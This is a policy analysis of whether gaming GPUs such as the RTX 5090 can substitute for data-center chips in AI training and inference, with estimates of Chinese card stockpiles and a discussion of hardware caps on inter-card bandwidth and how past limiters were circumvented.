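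Each participant in the training run needed at least eight B200s, which are data-center GPUs rather than gaming cards, and about 17 participants contributed at a time. An ordinary home connection would also have been too slow. With 20 participants, each one downloads 19 compressed updates of about 2 GB, and doing so in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second. The paper mentions a limit of 500 megabits per second per node, which seems consistent with this only if the limit applies to each GPU separately.

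Memory is the main reason gaming cards are missing from such runs. Every group in DiLoCo holds a complete copy of the model, and training a 72-billion-weight model at 16 bytes per weight takes 1.15 TB of memory. Each group would need 36 RTX 5090s with fast links between them.

Splitting the model over the internet avoids this. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a run in which 16 separate A100s each held part of a 100-billion-weight model, with three copies running side by side. Compression cut the activations passing between chips from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. The chips reached 31% utilization while training, about 65% of the speed Cruz expects from chips in one place. Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's token count. Cruz lists the RTX 4090 and 5090 as hardware for a later stage of the project.

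Several other methods address parts of the same problem:

- *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a model with 107 billion weights over a 1-gigabit network.
- Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, give each machine only some of a model's experts, so it needs less memory.
- *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) splits long texts among chips. Over 300-megabit links this was more than 20 times slower than in a data center until compression closed most of the gap, though the test used eight A100s and a small model.

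Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be a smaller obstacle than gathering enough computers. A company with a warehouse of gaming cards has already gathered its hardware and can lay its own network cables. It could use DiLoCo to link groups of servers cheaply and keep the heavy traffic inside each group. That should be easier than training over the internet, but no public training run has used thousands of gaming cards this way.

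### Work that needs little communication

AI companies now spend much of their computing power on work other than pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They run models for customers, improve them with reinforcement learning and test new ideas on small models. Gaming cards suit much of this work better than they suit pretraining. The table gives typical amounts of data, which vary by model.

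| Work | What cards exchange | Suitability of gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a very large model | Many gigabytes at every step | Poor |
| Pretraining a model with a few billion weights | A few gigabytes at every step | Good in one cluster |
| Fine-tuning with small add-on matrices | About 80 MB at every step | Good |
| Inference, split by layers | About 16 KB per token | Good, but weaker with long texts |
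| Generating data for reinforcement learning | New weights every few steps | Good if the model fits |
| Small research experiments | Nothing between separate experiments | Good |

Inference matters most, because a buyer can download a strong open-weight model and run it without paying for training. A model with 32 billion weights takes 16 GB at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on one RTX 4090 or 5090. A company can put a copy on every card and divide its users among them, and the cards never need to communicate with each other.

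Larger models need several cards. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights needs five RTX 5090s. If each card holds some of the layers, the cards read their weights one after another, and a single user gets at most about 13 tokens per second. Two H100s can each read half the weights at the same time and reach about 48. The five gaming cards can serve other users while they wait, so this arrangement reduces their total output less than it reduces each user's speed.

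Mixture-of-experts models suit gaming cards better than dense models do. At 4 bits per weight, a model of Marin's size would need nine RTX 5090s, but generating each token requires reading only about 11.5 GB, so the upper limit for one user is about 156 tokens per second.

Long texts are harder to fit on a gaming card because the model stores data about every earlier token. For Llama's 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits, the data for one user's 100,000-token text takes about 33 GB, more than an RTX 5090's memory. AI agents often work with texts this long, which helps explain why Chinese buyers pay for cards with added memory.

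Volunteers with consumer GPUs can even run inference together over the internet, but slowly. BigScience's *Petals* lets each of them hold part of a model, and it generates up to 6 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B.

Reinforcement learning has become a second large use. The model tries many problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and it can take more computing than the training. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that used more than 800 computers over the internet, writing answers took four times as much computing power as training the model, according to Epoch AI. A company with few H100s could keep them for training and leave up to 80% of the computing in such a job to gaming cards.

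The slow links do little harm here, because the answers can come from a version of the model that is a few steps old. INTELLECT-2 used a model with 32 billion weights. Sending a new 16-bit version takes about 51 seconds over 10-gigabit Ethernet, and the cards can keep generating answers with the old version during that time.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a task, needs much less computation than pretraining. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train small add-on matrices. For a 7-billion-weight model, these might have 40 million weights, so cards training together exchange 80 MB of gradients instead of 14 GB. Fine-tuning every weight is also possible on modest hardware. *MegaTrain* (2026) keeps most of the data in the computer's main memory and trains a 14-billion-weight model on one RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, at 30 TFLOPS. At that speed, 100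 million tokens would take a little over three days. Pretraining the same model on a trillion tokens would take almost 90 years.

In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) adapted existing models over connections of about 200 megabits per second. By compressing both activations and gradients, they trained more than 40 times as fast as uncompressed training over the same slow connections, without losing quality. This does not mean that the method is as fast as training in a data center.

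Fine-tuning matters for export controls because it lets a military or surveillance agency adapt an open-weight model. This may take only a handful of cards, so a limit on total computing power is unlikely to prevent it.

Gaming cards contribute most directly to better models when they run small experiments. Before its main run, the Marin team trained four smaller models, the largest with 27.7 billion weights, to predict how the main model would behave. In one of them, the team found a problem that could have ruined the main run. According to Huxiu, these tests used about 1% as much computing as the main run, or some 2.7 × 10²² operations. At the speed of Puro-2B's second phase, 96 RTX 5090s could do that many in about 17 days.

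## How to estimate the total computing power of gaming cards

To get from the speed of one card to the capacity of a whole stock, an assessor multiplies four numbers:

operations = cards × usable speed × utilization × time

Benchmarks measure a card's usable speed, and tests on real clusters give a range for utilization, the share of that speed a job achieves. The number of cards is much harder to determine because nobody publishes it. An assessor has to start with worldwide shipments, narrow them to the models that matter for AI, and then estimate how many of those one company or country could obtain.

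### How many cards exist

Manufacturers shipped 11.2 million desktop graphics cards in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026). For the second quarter, TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* gives 12.5 million, while Jon Peddie Research's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026) gives a rounder 12 million. Club386's *Nvidia continues crushing competition, claiming 94% of discrete GPU market* cites a count of 11.48 million for the last quarter of 2025. Calculating the first quarter of 2026 from the 10% rise in the second brings the total for the year to September 2026 to about 46 million. The disagreement over the second quarter changes that total by only about 1%.

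Nvidia supplied 94% of the cards at the end of 2025 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*, 90% in the second quarter of 2026. At those shares, Nvidia supplied roughly 43 million cards in the year, but most of them have too little speed or memory to interest an AI company. The published totals don't separate RTX 5090s from $300 cards.

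An assessor can estimate how common a card model is from the hardware survey that the game store Steam runs among its users. About a year after its launch, the RTX 4090 was in 0.62% of the computers surveyed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 cards reportedly hoarded for sale to China*. Steam had about 132 million monthly users in 2021, so that share comes to about 820,000 cards. The survey is voluntary, and servers full of RTX 4090s don't run Steam, so this method leaves out the cards an assessor is looking for.

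Revenue offers a rough check on estimates of RTX 5090 sales. Jon Peddie Research's *Global add-in board market $8.8 billion in Q3’25* (2025) reports 12.0 million cards for that quarter, which gives an average price of about $733. If every RTX 5090 sold for $2,000 and all other cards averaged $600, the quarter's sales would have included about 1.1 million RTX 5090s. If the other cards averaged $650, the total would be about 740,000. Nobody publishes the average price of the other cards, and a $50 error in it changes the result by about a third, so this method can rule out very high counts but cannot give a precise one.

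Company filings work much better for data center chips than for gaming cards. Epoch AI takes the data center revenue in Nvidia's accounts and uses estimated prices to work out how many chips Nvidia shipped. It publishes the results in a database, *AI Chip Sales*, where most of the ranges span a factor of about two. Nvidia's data center revenue excludes gaming cards, and the database covers only dedicated AI chips, so gaming cards can be added to Epoch AI's figures to get a full total without counting them twice.

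Customs statistics group graphics cards with other computer parts, so they are of little use for counting one model. Import records for a single company can be more useful. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the missing chips went to China. This check requires both an import record and a site inventory, and nobody makes such inventories for gaming cards that pass through shops and small traders. Restricted Nvidia chips also enter China through university purchases, according to C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, so even a thorough audit of AI companies would miss some buyers.

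### Why the worldwide total misleads

Jon Peddie Research expected 152 million desktop graphics cards to be in use by the end of 2029. An assessor can compare these cards with the world's AI chips by converting both to H100-equivalents, a unit used by Epoch AI. A chip's H100-equivalent is its 8-bit speed without sparsity divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The RTX 5060, a $299 card from 2025, equals about 0.08 of an H100. If the average card were that fast, 152 million of them would equal about 12 million H100s.

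That looks very large next to the world's stock of dedicated AI chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to January 2026.

The comparison is close to meaningless because the cards are in the homes of people who bought them to play games, and no AI developer can put them to work. An RTX 5060 has 8 GB of memory, half of what a model with 32 billion weights needs at 4 bits per weight. Even if the owners volunteered their cards, home internet connections would rule out most training. A buyer who tried to purchase a large part of the world's supply would push up prices and attract regulators' attention long before succeeding.

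An estimate for export controls has to count the cards that one actor could gather in places with enough power, cooling and network capacity. For the strongest models, that number is probably in the hundreds of thousands a year at most.

### How many cards AI companies can gather

The most detailed recent evidence concerns the 84 GB RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia can lawfully sell in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese orders for the card totaled more than six million. But one of Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make no more than three million worldwide in 2027, and another said partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they requested.

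If that percentage applied to all the Chinese orders, the buyers would receive 300,000 to 600,000 cards, or 10% to 20% of Nvidia's maximum output. Counting every card ordered as a card delivered would then overstate the supply at least tenfold. Companies that expect rationing also have a reason to order more than they need.

Demand forecasts can be just as misleading. In May 2025, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Is Expected to Launch Special Version of RTX PRO 6000* predicted demand for 300,000 to 400,000 units of a version for China, about 40% of all RTX PRO 6000 shipments that year. A few months later, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the card.

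These cases suggest that Chinese buyers might obtain 10% to 40% of a model's output when sales are lawful. If Nvidia sells about a million units of its top gaming card each year, as the Steam estimate for the RTX 4090 suggests, Chinese buyers would get 100,000 to 400,000 of them. The RTX 5090 needs a license for export to China, so their share of that card should be about 10% or less.

Estimates of smuggled cards must also account for undetected cases. For data center chips, Epoch AI adds up the alleged cases, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and divides the result by an assumed detection rate. Its median rate is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. Suppose that court cases and press reports revealed 10,000 smuggled RTX 5090s. A detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 12,500, a rate of 25% would imply 40,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 100,000. The detection rate is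 probably lower for gaming cards than for servers.

Epoch AI checks its estimate by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. An assessor could do the same with the workshops that rebuild gaming cards, but nobody has counted them. If there were 10 to 100 workshops, each converting 1,000 to 4,000 cards a month, the yearly total would be between 120,000 and 4.8 million cards, a 40-fold range that is too wide to be of much use. For data center chips, where reporters have interviewed dozens of vendors, Epoch AI's two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

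### A worked example with 100,000 RTX 5090s

Suppose an AI company gathers 100,000 RTX 5090s and uses them on one training job for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each card has a usable 16-bit speed of 210 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilization, the total is:

100,000 × (210 × 10¹²) × 0.30 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations

At full load, 100,000 RTX 5090s would draw 57.5 megawatts. A data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI, so the whole site might need 115 megawatts. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists OpenAI's total computing capacity as 200 megawatts at the end of 2023 and 600 megawatts a year later. Blower-cooled RTX 5090s sell for about $5,000 each in China, so the cards would cost about $500 million.

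For comparison, OpenAI used about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. If these were A100s that ran for 90 days at 35% utilization, they did about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The gaming cards in the example would do more than twice as many, and about 43,000 of them could match that total in 90 days.

The 100,000 gaming cards in the example compare much less favorably with the hardware behind current models from the leading companies. The cards could do 18 times as many operations as Marin's planned run needs, but Marin is a research project. The leading companies rarely publish how many operations their training runs use, so an assessor has to estimate the number from their hardware. At the end of 2025, the American AI company xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If xAI used half of them for one job for 90 days at 30% utilization,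 they would do about 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 15 times as many as the gaming cards.

### Which assumption decides the answer

The table shows the same calculation for other card counts and utilization levels, always with RTX 5090s running for 90 days at 16-bit precision.

| Cards | 15% utilization | 30% utilization | 60% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²⁴ |
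| 100,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 9.8 × 10²⁶ |

Plausible values for utilization span about a factor of four. The high end is close to the 59% that the Puro-2B team reached with 96 RTX 5090s, and the low end allows for congestion and breakdowns in a cluster far larger than any researchers have tested. Plausible card counts span a factor of 100, so better evidence about the number of cards would improve the estimate much more than another benchmark would.

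The estimate also depends on the number format. With mostly 8-bit calculations, the Puro-2B team sustained 192 trillion operations per second on each card, three times the 63 trillion in the worked example. At that speed, 100,000 cards would do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That speed is optimistic for such a large cluster, but an estimate based on 16-bit training can still be too low.

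Utilization also falls as the number of cards grows, because cards in a larger cluster spend more time waiting for each other. If utilization fell from 30% to 15% as a buyer went from 100,000 cards to a million, ten times the cards would do only five times the work. A buyer with a million cards would probably get more work done by splitting them among many smaller jobs.

Inference has no such penalty. An RTX 5090 can hold a model with 32 billion weights at 4 bits each and generate up to 112 tokens per second for a single user. At that rate, 100,000 cards serving one user each could generate almost a trillion tokens a day, and more if each card served several users at once. These cards could therefore run a published model for a very large number of people, even though they fall far short of what a leading training run requires.

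### The IAPS forecasts to 2035

IAPS's study of consumer GPUs is the most thorough public attempt to forecast a Chinese stockpile, but it predates the RTX 5090. The researchers simulated how many high-end gaming cards Chinese buyers could acquire by 2035 if they wanted as many as possible. To assess the cards' disadvantage in large training jobs, they reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts on distributed computing.

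They ran the simulation for three scenarios:

- **Baseline.** Chinese buyers import cards legally and hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeeded and policy on gaming cards stayed much the same.
- **Massive investment.** The buyers spend heavily on legal imports and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible because BIS would probably react, and treated it as an upper bound.
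- **Improved enforcement.** The buyers have less access to legal imports and must get some of their cards through illicit trade.

A well-funded effort could build a supercomputer with hundreds of thousands or millions of cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could reduce that number to about a third. IAPS expected gaming cards' speed disadvantage in large training jobs to grow, but still concluded that the stockpile could quickly replicate GPT-4 and, within five years, train a model with as much computing power as it then expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5.

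Chinese companies have since bought cards faster than these forecasts might suggest. They reportedly bought a million gaming and workstation cards in one year, which is within the range IAPS gave for ten years. The comparison is rough, because IAPS studied only consumer cards and considered a single stockpile, while the real purchases went to many companies. The claim about GPT-4 also holds in theory, since 43,000 RTX 5090s would be enough.

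The forecast was less accurate on policy. IAPS expected massive imports to trigger countermeasures from BIS. The US government restricted memory bandwidth in April 2025 but left the speed threshold for gaming cards at 4,800 TPP. All three scenarios depend on American policy and Chinese buyers' choices, but the Chinese government refused import permits for the RTX 5090 D V2.

IAPS also assumed that Chinese AI chips would be about as fast as high-end gaming cards. But Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, nearly four times the RTX 5090's usable training speed. A company that can get enough Huawei chips therefore has less reason to stockpile gaming cards.

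The future size of the gaming market is also uncertain. In December 2025, Jon Peddie Research expected card shipments to shrink by 0.7% a year until 2029. By November 2026, it expected them to shrink by 9.1% a year until 2028. A shrinking market would leave fewer cards for a stockpiler to collect, and a forecast that changes this much in a year is a weak basis for a projection to 2035.

### Comparison with China's other chips

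IAPS estimated that the stockpile would have at most a fifth of the computing power of China's domestically made AI chips. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 528,000 a year at that rate, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) cites public US estimates of a few hundred thousand chips for the whole of 2025, which is broadly consistent with that rate. China's output reportedly doubled in 2026, so Huawei may have reached about 1.06 million H100-equivalents a year.

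A card just under the 4,800 TPP limit equals 0.3 of an H100 on Epoch AI's measure. The million lawful cards therefore come to at most 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 150,000 if the average card is half that fast. One year's purchases equal 14% to 57% of a year of Huawei's output, depending on the combination of figures used. IAPS's estimate of a fifth or less is still possible, but most of the range is above it. Including other Chinese chipmakers' output would lower the percentages.

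Some of Huawei's supposedly domestic chips used dies made abroad. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. Each 910C contains two dies, so this was enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected Chinese factories to supply the dies as this stock ran out.

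The next table puts gaming cards beside the other sources of computing power available to Chinese companies.

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Data center chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| One million lawful gaming and workstation cards | At most 300,000 |
| H20 chips imported before the April 2025 restriction | About 220,000 |
| 300,000 to 600,000 RTX PRO 5500s | At most 90,000 to 180,000 |
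| Huawei shipments, last quarter of 2025 | 132,000 |
| 100,000 RTX 5090s | 42,000 |

The figures for smuggling and the H20 come from Epoch AI, which estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total. This implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding gaming cards. The million legal cards would add at most 15%. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases also excludes gaming cards. For example, it lists the ALX Solutions case as about 1,600 H100s, although at least one ALX shipment also contained RTX 4090s.

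H100-equivalents overstate the computing power of gaming cards for training. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 of an H100 by its 8-bit speed, but only 0.21 in 16-bit training because of the way GeForce cards handle running totals. The unit also leaves out memory and links between chips, where gaming cards are weakest.

Gaming cards' share of China's total computing power depends on which better chips China can get. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that importing the most H200s US policy allows would increase China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. 280,000 H200s would bring the Chinese developer DeepSeek's computing power up to that of xAI's Colossus 2 data center as of March 2026. It would take about 930,000 RTX 5090 D V2 gaming cards to match the 8-bit speed of those H200s.

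If few H200s reach China, its total will be smaller, and gaming and workstation cards will make up more of it. The think tank IFP estimated that, with no American AI chip exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. In that case, gaming and workstation cards equivalent to a few hundred thousand H100s would add substantially to China's total but barely change the American lead.

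## Limiting how many gaming cards can work together

Another approach is to limit the data that gaming cards can exchange, so that a single card stays fast for games but thousands of them work poorly together. Most players use one card, while advanced AI training, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* points out, depends on many chips working together efficiently. The limit would therefore mainly affect AI developers, and regulators would have less reason to slow the card itself.

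### What BIS asked for in 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for designs of this kind in October 2023, in the same rule that put the RTX 4090 under export controls. It wanted technical ways to stop controlled chips from working "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train large models with dangerous capabilities. BIS could then exempt chips with such a limit.

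BIS gave the example of a product with up to 256 AI chips, plus their processors and network cards, all connected by fast links. The product could exchange no more than 1 GB per second with anything outside it, in at least one direction. Each device might prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key in a tamperproof part of the chip. BIS asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, and for comments on their cost, their timeline and the demand for such products.

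Nvidia got around BIS's first limit on link speed with the A800 and H800, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. But that limit allowed each chip to exchange almost 600 GB per second with others. A limit of 1 GB per second for a whole set is far stricter, so the old limit's failure is weak evidence that this one would fail.

Allowing 256 gaming cards to work together would be too generous. At the speed per card that the Puro-2B team reached with 96 RTX 5090s, 256 of them could do about 3.8 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, roughly 80% of the number used to train Covenant-72B.

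The replies to BIS differed on whether gaming cards should have such limits. *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, suggested that chips might need remote approval to join a cluster above a certain size or link speed. It also suggested that regulation could require cluster limits in all GPUs. In January, the think tank CNAS (2024) had argued for putting control features mainly on data center chips. It thought limited features on consumer GPUs might be useful if the United States controlled those GPUs in the future, although export controls had covered the RTX 4090 since the previous November.

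### RAND's fixed set

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) extended the deadline for comments to January 17, 2024. The day after that deadline, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, whose subtitle repeats the wording of BIS's question. The paper discusses two mechanisms that could limit the use of US-designed chips and how attackers might defeat them, according to the abstract in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

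One of the two is the "fixed set", which Kulp and a larger group later developed further. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the parts of such a system. Together with BIS's example, they give roughly this design:

1. The manufacturer assembles a group of chips and authorizes each one to communicate at full speed only with the others in the group.
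2. The chips check each other's identity. One sends a random number, the other signs it with its secret key, and the first checks the signature.
3. The chips encrypt the data they exchange, so a device without the right key cannot use it.
4. All other devices share a slow connection to the group, such as the 1 GB per second in BIS's example.
5. The chips test themselves for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and shut down if they find any.

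O'Gara and colleagues leave open the size of the group and the speed of the slow connection. They also describe a more flexible version, the adjustable cap, in which a regulator can raise or lower the number of other chips each chip may communicate with. A university could then get permission to combine 16 cards without buying special hardware.

Some of the necessary parts exist. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic, but it would probably need more to encrypt NVLink traffic. Cluster management software can already show which chips are connected, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that regulators could rely on it, because an operator might cheaply tamper with it. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective.

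### What it would cost gamers

BIS's example puts the computer's processor and network card inside the set. This works for servers that leave the factory complete, but PC owners replace motherboards, sell cards and move them between computers, and someone would have to authorize each change. Even in data centers, O'Gara and colleagues consider replacing broken parts an unsolved problem. A gaming card would probably have to be a set by itself, with the rest of the PC outside it.

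The PCIe slot then becomes the main difficulty. O'Gara and colleagues warn that chips without direct links could still exchange data through the host computer's processor, though more slowly. Data center chips normally use faster direct links, but recent gaming cards can only exchange data through the slot. Games use the same slot to load textures and shapes into the card's memory. If it were limited to 1 GB per second, filling an RTX 5090's 32 GB would take 32 seconds instead of half a second, and many large games would stutter. Encryption doesn't help, because the game runs on the processor and needs access to the data. The card also can't reliably distinguish textures from AI data, since both are long lists of numbers.

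BIS would have accepted a limit on data transfer in only one direction. Games load a lot of data into the card but take little out, because the finished frames leave through the monitor cable. Training has to send results out. A cap on outgoing data would therefore spare most desktop players, but not players whose gaming laptops send frames to the screen through the main processor, as some do. Sending frames this way takes about 2 GB per second at 4K and 60 frames per second.

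The table shows the effect of four possible caps on RTX 5090s. The training columns reuse the earlier examples of a 7-billion-weight model on 64 cards and a 13-billion-weight model in a pipeline. A 4K game recording needs about 6 MB per second.

| Cap on outgoing data per card | Gradient exchange among 64 cards | Pipeline traffic for one 4,096-token text | Tokens per second through a split 70-billion-weight model | Recording a 4K game |
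|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB per second | 28 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 61,000 | Works |
| 100 MB per second | 4.6 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 6,100 | Works |
| 10 MB per second | 46 minutes | 8 seconds | 610 | Works |
| 1 MB per second | 7.7 hours | 84 seconds | 61 | Fails |

Even the loosest cap would ruin ordinary training on 64 cards, which need less than 3 seconds to calculate each step. Pipelines are harder to stop, because if ten cards share the 13-billion-weight model, each spends about 0.25 seconds calculating its part of a text, and a cap of 1 GB per second would barely slow them. A cap of 100 MB per second would cut them to less than a third of their normal speed, but compression could undo that. The Orion-100B project compressed its activations 64-fold, and with the same compression a pipeline could run at nearly full speed at 10 MB per second.

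A cap on data transfer would have to be close to 1 MB per second to prevent skilled AI engineers from working around it. At that rate, players couldn't record a 4K game, and an artist would wait half a minute to save one uncompressed 4K image. Regulators therefore couldn't set an effective cap without players noticing it.

### Training with less communication

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how low a cap would have to be for data center chips. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. Each group had to send about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second, and receive the same amount.

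They then assumed that developers could compress the gradients 100-fold and exchange them only once every 100 steps, which cuts the requirement by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB per second. BIS's limit of 1 GB per second is 1/131 of what the ordinary method needs but 76 times what the low-communication method needs. The limit would have seriously hindered the training methods of 2023 but done little to hinder the methods that produced Covenant-72B.

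Scher and Thiergart suggested capping a whole group at 125 KB per second in each direction to slow even low-communication training about 100-fold. They acknowledged that loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so their design would allow a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. They considered this feasible in less than two years because inspectors and security cameras could check the cables. Nobody can inspect millions of home PCs, so a gaming card would have to enforce the limit itself.

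Gaming cards are at a disadvantage to H100s in groups of 128 because each group needs a complete copy of the model, and a group of one RTX 5090 can train at most 2 billion weights. A larger model would have to be split into a pipeline across several cards, and the traffic between them would hit the cap each time the pipeline processed a text. A limit on gaming cards could therefore stay effective longer than the same limit on large groups of data center chips.

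Such a limit would still lose effect as compression improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that fixed sets may bring modest near-term benefits, but that progress in distributed training could quickly erode them. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic because they doubt training will ever need as little communication as inference, but they also expect regulators will need to revise the limits over time.

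### Inference under a cap

Inference needs almost no communication if the model fits on one card. Scher and Thiergart count 17 bits per token of text, even without compression. An RTX 5090 that generates 112 tokens per second therefore sends out about 240 bytes per second, and the strictest cap in the table would allow more than 4,000 times that. A cap on outgoing data also would not slow the loading of the model's weights, which travel into the card as a game's textures do.

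The same is true when cards write answers for reinforcement learning, because they only need to receive new weights and send back text. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that their proposed limits might not slow training much if most of its computing power came to be used for inference that produces training data. A year later, INTELLECT-2 was already using most of its computing power this way.

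The cap also makes little difference for small specialized models that fit on one card or a handful, because it is designed to break up clusters of thousands. In its February 2024 comments to BIS, CNAS (2024) argued that developers could build models for particular applications of concern fairly cheaply on uncontrolled hardware such as gaming GPUs.

A strict cap on the data rate between cards would slow inference with models too large for one card. At 1 MB per second, cards sharing a 70-billion-weight model could process only 61 tokens per second across all users, so reading a 10,000-token document would take almost three minutes.

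### Limits that makers have already set

Nvidia has limited its gaming cards in several ways for commercial reasons, and these limits give some idea of what a government limit might achieve.

The RTX 3090 generation was the last GeForce generation with an NVLink connector. The connector linked two cards at about 112 GB per second, counting both directions, compared with 64 GB per second through the PCIe slot. Because it could link only two cards, most traffic in an eight-card server went through PCIe anyway. Removing it mainly hurt people with two cards in one workstation, and clusters of RTX 4090s have trained models efficiently without it.

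Nvidia's standard driver also prevents recent GeForce cards from sending data directly to each other through the PCIe slot. On the Puro-2B team's server, this nearly halved the speed at which the cards exchanged data. In the earlier eight-card training example, the restriction adds only about 0.8 seconds to a step of roughly 22 seconds, and the team avoided the delay by using a modified driver.

The half-speed limit on 16-bit training in GeForce tensor cores slows AI developers considerably, while players hardly notice it. Nvidia enforces it in the chip, and no modified driver is known to remove it. Developers can avoid part of the slowdown by training with 8-bit numbers, as the Puro-2B team did. But the limit affects a student with one card as much as a company with thousands, and it doesn't stop the cards from working together.

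The GeForce driver license bars data center use without affecting gamers. It probably discourages large cloud companies, which depend on Nvidia for their other chips and are easy to sue. But O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming cards and connected them for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms. They think chipmakers might want hardware features that enforce such terms, since a company that trains on gaming cards is not buying the more expensive data center chips.

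IAPS wants makers to void the warranty of gaming cards that they suspect customers in countries of concern have used in data centers, and to refuse support and software updates for them. This would affect a company that buys new cards from an official distributor, but rebuilt cards have no official warranty, and their owners can still download the standard driver. IAPS also recommends that makers look for technical ways to make gaming cards more distinct from data center chips, which would help BIS eventually replace the marketing test.

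### The mining limiter as a test case

Nvidia once tried to make gaming cards bad at one job while keeping them good at games. In 2021 people were buying GeForce cards in large numbers to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid computer owners for solving mathematical puzzles. Nvidia added a limiter that roughly halved the cards' mining speed. The company wanted to get "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

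| Date | What happened | Share of full mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the RTX 3060 with the first limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver that lacks the limiter | Restriction lifted on the RTX 3060 |
| May 2021 | Nvidia introduces an updated limiter on more cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | Mining software recovers part of the speed | 70% |
| May 7, 2022 | The mining company NiceHash announces a full unlock for all but two models | 100% |
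| Later in May 2022 | NiceHash partly unlocks the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080 | About 90% |

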